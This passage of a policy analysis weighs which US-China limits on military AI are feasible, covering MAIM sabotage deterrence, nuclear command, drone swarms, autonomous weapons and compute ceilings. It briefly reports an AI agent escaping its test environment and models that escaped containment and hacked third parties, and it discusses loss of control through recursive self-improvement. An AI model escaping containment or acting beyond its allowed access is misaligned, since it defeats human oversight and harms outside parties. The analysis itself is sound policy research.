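This argument is strong against a single equal limit on AI but weaker against an exchange of concessions. States have long used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to prevent war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued both aims in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state that leads in AI might accept a limit where its rival is catching up fastest, or give up something in AI in return for a concession on another weapon.

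NIPP also argues that agreements fail after governments sign them. In its view, Washington is often reluctant to accuse others of violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and it keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. This would be a particular danger with AI, because a government that did not want to see a violation could easily accept an innocent explanation for suspicious software.

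### Trust before or after cooperation

American and Chinese officials may also disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while in China's diplomatic and security culture trust is more commonly a precondition for cooperation. If an American delegation offered inspections to build trust, its Chinese counterparts might therefore reply that they could not consider them until trust existed.

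The weaker side usually has more to lose from transparency, particularly if it relies on concealment, so culture may not be the main reason for demanding trust first. A Chinese official who makes this demand may want assurance that the United States will not use what it learns to plan an attack, which is much the same as Coe and Vaynman's second requirement. The demand can also be a convenient way to refuse without publicly rejecting the idea.

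China has not always made trust a condition for arms control. It has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and it endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024, when relations with Washington were poor. Xiao does not expect China and the United States to trust each other on AI, but still favours limited technical exchanges. These exchanges would require China to reveal much less than an inspection of its forces would, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a limit on military AI.

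### Sabotage instead of agreement

If rivals can't agree on limits, each could threaten to stop the other by force. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence rather than ordinary military AI. It is meant to deter a state from trying to build superintelligence alone by making it expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

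Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the premises:

- A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others and might even be able to neutralise their nuclear weapons. They could not rely on its promises.
- The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people. A small lead could grow quickly, and people might lose control of the result.
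- Sabotage is feasible. Data centres are hard to hide, most laboratories have poor security, and few suppliers can make the best chips.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests, using a mathematical model, why a threat might be necessary. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the loss the attacker incurs by striking, whether or not the strike succeeds. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If π is 50%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. Doubling *D* raises this to 2,020, so a first strike is easier to deter when retaliation would do more damage.

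The race to AGI works differently in the model. A catastrophe would harm both states whichever caused it, and neither can make it less likely by waiting, because its rival would go ahead. *D* therefore drops out of the calculation, and fear of disaster slows neither state. MAIM would add a punishment for the state that races.

Critics have attacked each part of the argument for MAIM. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. A state could protect its forces with decoys, random movements and command systems isolated from outside networks, and an attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If they are right, a rival's AI project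 is less threatening than Hendrycks and Khoja think. But, as Karl Mueller observes in the Kreps collection, leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and a mistaken fear could still lead to an attack.

Mazarr, of RAND, also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Better protection against hackers could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage became impossible, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

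States may also find it hard to tell when to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable reason to respond, while AI research provides no such moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which asks how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence, David Abecassis thinks a recursion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could intervene. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

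Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of a recursion would be a usable red line, and that by most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that threats don't have to be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show where its limits are. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who attacked. They think the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce that danger by adding warnings and agreed steps.

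The last of these replies is reasonable if states would attack anyway. The others are less convincing. A rival may never have wanted to attack the power grid in peacetime, so the grid's survival doesn't show that vague threats protected it. Minor sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because engineers who found malicious code in a data centre would not know whether it was a warning or the start of a war. Incident channels are meant to prevent that confusion.

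Past sabotage of nuclear programmes offers little guidance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. None of these targets could threaten its attackers as China or Russia could threaten the United States, and the cyberattacks did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

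In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 25% chance that MAIM would work in practice. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The first figure looks high, because no official Chinese text has yet described an American lead in AI as a threat to China's survival. Lowering it to 30% would reduce the overall chance to about 11%.

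MAIM would still require some agreement between states. Delaney thinks its long-term stability depends on verification, and Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss red lines and inspect data centres. They advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Each government would have to leave valuable laboratories visible and vulnerable to an enemy, and states usually reject inspections because they fear this exposure.

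*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI systems more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr would add formal promises not to attack a rival's AI. A country that expects its data centres to survive an attack has less reason to strike early, and it can strengthen them without a rival's agreement. But resilience does not limit AI capabilities, so it would not reassure a government that fears what a rival's data centres might produce.

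### Limits that rivals have accepted

Some sceptics underestimate how much rivals can gain from restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, because the downsides of winning the race might outweigh the benefits. It also discusses earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

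In an invented example, each state gains 10 units if both hold back and nothing if both race. A state that races alone gains 4, because it still risks disaster, and one that holds back alone loses 10. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that is at least 63% confident in its rival's restraint. If racing alone were worth 15, racing would be the better choice however confident the state was. Sceptics and optimists mostly disagree about whether the true value of racing alone is closer to 4 or to 15. For ordinary military AI, such as software that finds ships, 15 looks more realistic, since using it does not obviously risk a catastrophe for its owner.

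A historical analysis in War on the Rocks finds that tense relations do not rule out arms control either. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty within a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rivals can give up weapons they value. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the Americans first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later proposed a sensor outside one Soviet plant that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor made inspections less revealing,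 as in the last column of the numerical example.

The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists it with the abandoned treaties on Open Skies and on conventional forces in Europe, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023. Sceptics can fairly say that none of these agreements survived once hostility returned. Even so, the INF Treaty kept a class of missiles out of both arsenals for most of three decades, and a limit on AI that lasted a third as long would still cover many generations of models.

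Limits on use can work without inspections. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. An AI-assisted cyberattack would be harder to deter in this way because the victim might not know who was responsible.

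The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from possessing biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Military software is even easier to hide than anthrax, so a ban on possessing it would probably fail in the same way unless states found a form of inspection they could accept.

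## Candidate limits tested one by one

The sceptics' arguments apply to some limits much more than to others. Hardly any government wants software that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, but most armed forces want software that can find a missile launcher. Five questions help to separate promising limits from hopeless ones:

1. Do officials or specialists on both sides describe the danger in their own writing?
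2. Could each side accept the limit without losing an advantage it values?
3. Would the other side notice a breach?
4. Do the key words mean the same thing in both capitals?
5. Would the limit still be worth keeping if other countries, companies or criminals ignored it?

Counting the favourable answers would be misleading, because some matter more in combination. A state's ability to hide a violation is less of a problem when it would gain little by cheating. If a state gains 2 units by breaking a limit and loses 100 if its rival finds out, a 2% chance of discovery cancels the gain. If it gains 50 units, the chance of discovery must be 50% to cancel the gain.

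### No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement of 2024 was only a declaration by two leaders. Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally renounced them.

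Neither the United States nor China would give up much by agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains, nobody could trust an AI system with a launch decision unless it could withstand an enemy's attempts to feed it false data, and developers have found such robustness very hard to achieve. They also have no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 already calls for keeping a person in the loop.

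*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) doubts that states will agree to limit AI in nuclear weapons, because checking compliance would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions would also be hard to check, but this matters less because a state would gain little by cheating. The main exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders, the concern that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

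The word "effective" is a bigger difficulty. Experts at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had promised human control but had no agreed understanding of what it meant in practice. In a survey published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026), Saalman looks for the points at which China, India and the United States may be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control", but has to draw on media and industry reports because official policy is so unclear. A ban on software giving the launch order would avoid most of this confusion, but it would still let AI shape what the president sees.

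The Arms Control Association also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A commentary in Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, urged the two countries to ban integrating nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. They would first have to decide whether a cruise missile, which also flies itself, is an autonomous system. Adding this ban would make it harder to bring Russia into the agreement, because Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone.

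The United States and China could realistically agree to a written ban on letting AI make launch decisions. The ban would hold even if Russia or North Korea refused to join, because automating launches in response would not make the United States or China safer.

### No cyberattack on nuclear command

Several experts have proposed rules against attacking nuclear command networks (NC3). In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange of essays that Sisson opens, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl suggests that the Lima statement add a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3. The proposals that Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao published in September 2026, described in a Reuters report, concern only attacks that AI starts by itself. None of the three proposals would cover an attack that people carried out without AI.

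| Attack on NC3 | Sisson and Jiang | Kahl | Ban on attacks by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks without orders | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| An officer orders an AI agent to attack | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| An officer attacks with ordinary malware | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The most useful ban would be the broadest, one that protects a target whether or not AI is used against it. A Chinese officer who finds malicious code in a launch network will be just as alarmed if a person wrote it as if AI did. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem", in which AI hacking tools are likely to sit in civilian as well as military networks, and an outsider can hardly tell which drones or satellites use AI. If the ban is defined by the target, nobody needs to find out whether AI was used.

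All three powers have reason to fear such an attack, but each may also want to be able to carry one out. An American president might hope to disable an enemy's missiles before launch, and Chinese commanders might want to blind American warning satellites.

A ban has even greater drawbacks when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Sun Chenghao, who also replies to Sisson, notes that separating the two systems is often technically infeasible, since the same missiles, bombers and satellite links can serve both. Suppose China uses one satellite to carry nuclear orders and to direct conventional missiles at American ships. In a war over Taiwan, a complete ban would protect that satellite and give China a reason to send more of its conventional traffic through it, which American commanders would be unlikely to accept.

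A pledge limited to peacetime would be easier to accept. It could be extended to wartime for links that serve only nuclear forces, but publishing a list of those links would help an attacker, and without a list an attacker could claim not to have known which links were covered.

"Interfere" also needs a definition, because neither government will promise to stop spying, and spying requires much the same access as sabotage. Kahl proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as intentional disruption and what as an accident. That would help after an incident, but a defender would still not know what an intruder intended.

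Defenders search nuclear networks carefully and might discover a breach, but they could blame the wrong country, especially if a third party planted false clues. An attacker could also avoid the network. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with 32 experts, warns of AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. Blackmailing or deceiving a launch officer could do as much harm as hacking, without breaking a promise about cyberattacks.

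A peacetime pledge therefore looks possible, but a ban that would hold during a war does not.

### Restraint in tracking launchers and submarines

Chinese nuclear specialists most fear better tracking of nuclear forces, but they seldom propose limiting it directly. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes a mutual promise of no first use. A direct limit might copy the submarine sanctuaries that arms controllers discussed during the Cold War, areas of ocean that would have been closed to anti-submarine forces. The two countries could keep underwater drones out of agreed patrol areas, or promise not to train software to follow missile launchers.

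The United States does not fear for its nuclear deterrent as China does, so it would gain little from a limit on tracking missile launchers. It would also lose a great deal, because the satellites and software that find Chinese launchers can also find tanks, ships and North Korean missiles. Perry World House reports that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, spoke of developing "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war. A government that wants usable nuclear options will probably also want to know where its opponent's weapons are.

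China could not tell whether the United States was complying, because a satellite takes the same picture whatever software examines it afterwards. A submarine's crew might hear a drone following them, but a complaint from their government would reveal roughly where the submarine had been.

American and Soviet arms control treaties relied on surveillance and protected the satellites that each side used to count the other's missiles. A ban on watching launchers would make a future limit on launcher numbers harder to check. Companies that sell satellite images and American allies that hunt submarines could also undermine the ban.

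Restraint in tracking mobile launchers has the weakest prospects of all the candidate limits. Even perfect American compliance might not reassure China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Problem Analysis and Policy Recommendations* argues that both real and imagined improvements in surveillance make mobile launchers seem more vulnerable. China can do more to protect its launchers by using decoys and moving the launchers more often than by relying on American restraint.

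### Limits on drone swarms near nuclear forces

A limit on swarms might forbid each side from bringing them within a set distance of the other's nuclear bases. This would add little in peacetime, because sending armed drones into another country to approach its missiles would already look like an attack. It would also give little protection in wartime. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour crosses a 100-kilometre zone in 40 minutes, and the drones that Ukraine hid on lorries in June 2025 took off from inside Russia.

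That attack also shows how hard it would be to define a swarm. Drones in a swarm normally coordinate with one another, but Ukraine's had separate operators. A definition broad enough to include Ukraine's attack would also cover many ordinary conventional attacks. Ukraine was also a third party to relations between the nuclear powers, and its drones were cheap enough for many other countries to copy.

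Chinese military writers and Russia's nuclear doctrine both treat mass drone attacks as a danger, but China and the United States want large numbers of drones for a possible war over Taiwan. Conventional missile launch sites may also be near nuclear ones, so neither side is likely to put the whole area off limits to attack.

In the exchange with Sisson, Kahl proposes that the two countries notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms and afterwards share what they learned about safety. Each could check for itself whether the other was giving notice, because it would sometimes see an unannounced exercise. Beijing Review's commentary would add special channels for managing the risks of unmanned platforms. Advance notice could stop a commander from mistaking an exercise for an attack, though a government planning a surprise attack could announce an exercise to disguise its preparations.

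### Limits on autonomous weapons

Many governments, along with groups such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, want binding limits on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the United States and its allies promote voluntary guidelines instead. It adds that nuclear risks have received much less attention in these debates.

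RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) proposes that US law require the president to sign an "AI Finding" for any AI system that becomes part of lethal targeting, similar to the formal "finding" already required before certain secret operations. Washington could then demand the same transparency from China's Central Military Commission. The United States could adopt this rule without waiting for China, but a president's approval of a type of drone would not cover its individual targets. China would also have little reason to publish its own approvals.

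A treaty covering all autonomous weapons does badly on nearly every question. Armed forces want drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and inspectors cannot see which code a drone will run. The American and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon differ widely, and many other countries can make these weapons.

Some Chinese experts would go further than their government's narrow definition. Sun argues that when a weapon system identifies targets, a person must either approve each action or supervise and be able to intervene. Sun thinks surveillance and supply systems could gradually come to work without constant supervision. Sun also warns that people nominally in charge often do little more than give formal approval. An officer supervising 50 fast drones might have the power to stop them but not enough time to do it.

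Kahl's suggestion for peacetime is more promising. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when fighters intercept an aircraft or one ship shadows another. Neither side normally expects to fire in these encounters, so both would lose little by waiting for a human decision. Each side would certainly notice if the other fired, although it might not learn whether a person had approved the shot. The rule would probably have to exempt weapons that fire only at incoming missiles, because there may be no time for approval. With that exception, China and the United States could plausibly agree to the rule long before they agree on limits for autonomous weapons in war.

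### Joint action against misuse by others

Xiao calls preventing misuse by non-state actors "perhaps [the] most promising area" for the renewed US-China dialogue. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify categories of infrastructure that deserve protection and consider voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also act together against terrorists and fraudsters, and make each country's labels for AI-generated content readable in the other.

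Specialists in both countries describe these dangers. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* consists of essays by members of the American and Chinese delegations to the Track II talks. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, told Brookings that anxiety about AI and national security was mutual. Chinese leaders say less about biological weapons than about hacking, but the AI safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 warns that AI could make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons easier to develop, and that open-source models make it easier for misuse to spread.

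Cooperation could still require sacrifices, though neither armed force would have to give up a weapon. American agencies might have to warn China about software flaws they would rather exploit, and Chinese companies might have to hold back open-weight models.

The main obstacle is that each government sees the other's AI industry as part of the problem. Reuters reported that in November Bessent called keeping the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. According to Xiao, Bessent had earlier suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry had called such ideas a double standard. If Washington mainly wants to restrict Chinese models, Beijing will see cooperation as another way to hold China back.

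Open models can also help defenders. Xiao describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. A complete ban on powerful open models would remove this help to defenders as well as the danger.

Words such as "misuse" and "terrorist" could cause trouble, particularly if Beijing applied them to political dissent. A list of specific acts, such as disabling a hospital's computers, would be safer. A government could still secretly protect hackers who worked for its intelligence service, and attackers in other countries could use models that are already public. But joint warnings and arrests would be useful even if many attackers escaped. States could realistically agree on action against a short list of crimes, but not on a common rule about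 which models companies may release.

### A halt or ceiling on the most advanced AI

Before the September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to help create more time to manage the risks of rapidly improving models. It cited internal AI models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties. Chris McGuire's proposal would constrain both countries' AI, though American AI only modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander reject it as too ambitious. One such constraint would be a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. A halt would go further and stop the training of more capable models.

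Official texts in both countries mention the danger of losing control, but both would give up a great deal by accepting a halt or ceiling. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Lu Chuanying calls AGI a "strategic asset" as well as a public good. McGuire's unequal constraints might appeal to Washington, but Beijing would probably reject them for the same reason.

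A ceiling would be easier to check than most military limits, and third countries would struggle to ignore it because so few companies make the best chips. But it would become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose these improvements halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could stay under the ceiling and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the ceiling was set. The two governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and could disagree each time.

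Negotiators would also have trouble naming what they wanted to stop. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so by its definition a ban on super intelligence would cover even a simple chatbot. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. A limit set as a number of computing operations would be much clearer than one based on either term, but Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept one while both prioritise winning or catching up.

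### The results

The table judges each limit as it would apply between the United States and China. "Yes" is favourable in every column.

| Candidate limit | Both sides name the danger | Little to give up | Breach noticeable | Words mean the same | Survives third parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | Within reach |
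| No cyberattack on NC3 | Yes | In peacetime | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Not yet; peacetime pledge possible |
| Restraint in tracking launchers and submarines | Mainly China | No | Rarely | No | No | Out of reach |
| Limits on drone swarms near nuclear forces | Mainly China | No | Often too late | No | No | Advance notice only |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Partly | No | Rarely | No | No | Peacetime rule only |
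| Joint action against non-state misuse | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Narrow cooperation within reach |
| Halt or ceiling on the most advanced AI | Partly | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Out of reach for now |

The capabilities that a rival fears most are often the hardest to limit, because their owner values them for what makes them threatening. Software that might find hidden missile launchers frightens China and appeals to American planners. A machine that can start a nuclear war by itself is much easier to ban, because almost nobody wants one.

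Attacks on NC3 only partly fit this pattern. Every side strongly fears them, but a limited pledge looks possible because every side is also vulnerable to them. By contrast, the United States has little reason to bargain over submarine tracking because it believes its own submarines are safe. Strong fear therefore helps negotiations when both sides share it, but may hinder them when only one does.

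Ease of verification explains less about which limits states would accept than the sceptics' arguments might suggest. A ban on AI launch decisions is one of the hardest limits to check but the easiest to agree on. A ceiling on training would be easier to check, but neither government seems ready to accept one. These are judgements about only seven cases, so they cannot establish a general rule. The limits that are easiest to agree on may also achieve the least. A ban on AI launch decisions, for example, would leave American planners just as able to search for Chinese launchers.

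Perry World House has launched a project to find measures on AI and nuclear risk that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It suggests that such agreements may have more potential than those in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. That seems true of limits on AI in launch decisions and command networks, but not of limits on tracking and drone swarms, because those capabilities threaten the nuclear forces themselves.

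Perry World House also thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of making rules for a technology that changes so quickly. Armed forces take years to absorb new tools, so an agreement reached now could shape how they use AI before their habits are fixed. This is a good argument for rules on nuclear command, but a weaker one for a ceiling on advanced AI, because the companies that train the models can adopt a new method much faster than an army can. Perry World House sees one advantage in commercial involvement, which is that some standards and testing methods are already public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

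### What would change the closest verdicts

The ban on attacking NC3 and joint action against non-state misuse are the closest cases.

The verdict on NC3 would improve if both governments included a peacetime pledge in the memorandum their armed forces are planning. Published orders telling cyber forces to stay out of nuclear networks would be stronger evidence. Spending on separate communications for nuclear and conventional forces would be stronger still, because a government that planned to hide its conventional traffic behind the pledge would keep the two systems together. If either country found the other's malware in a launch network, or refused even a peacetime pledge after serious talks, the ban should move to "out of reach".

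Joint action against misuse is only just within reach. It would be a bad sign if a year of official dialogue produced no agreed list of unacceptable attacks, or if China refused to meet after new American sanctions on its AI companies. The best test would be a real case in which one government gives the other evidence about a criminal group on the other's territory. If the police there shut down the group's servers even though all its victims were in the rival country, their government would have given something up to cooperate, and the cooperation would have worked. If the group had official protection and carried on, it would be wrong to call the problem "non-state misuse".
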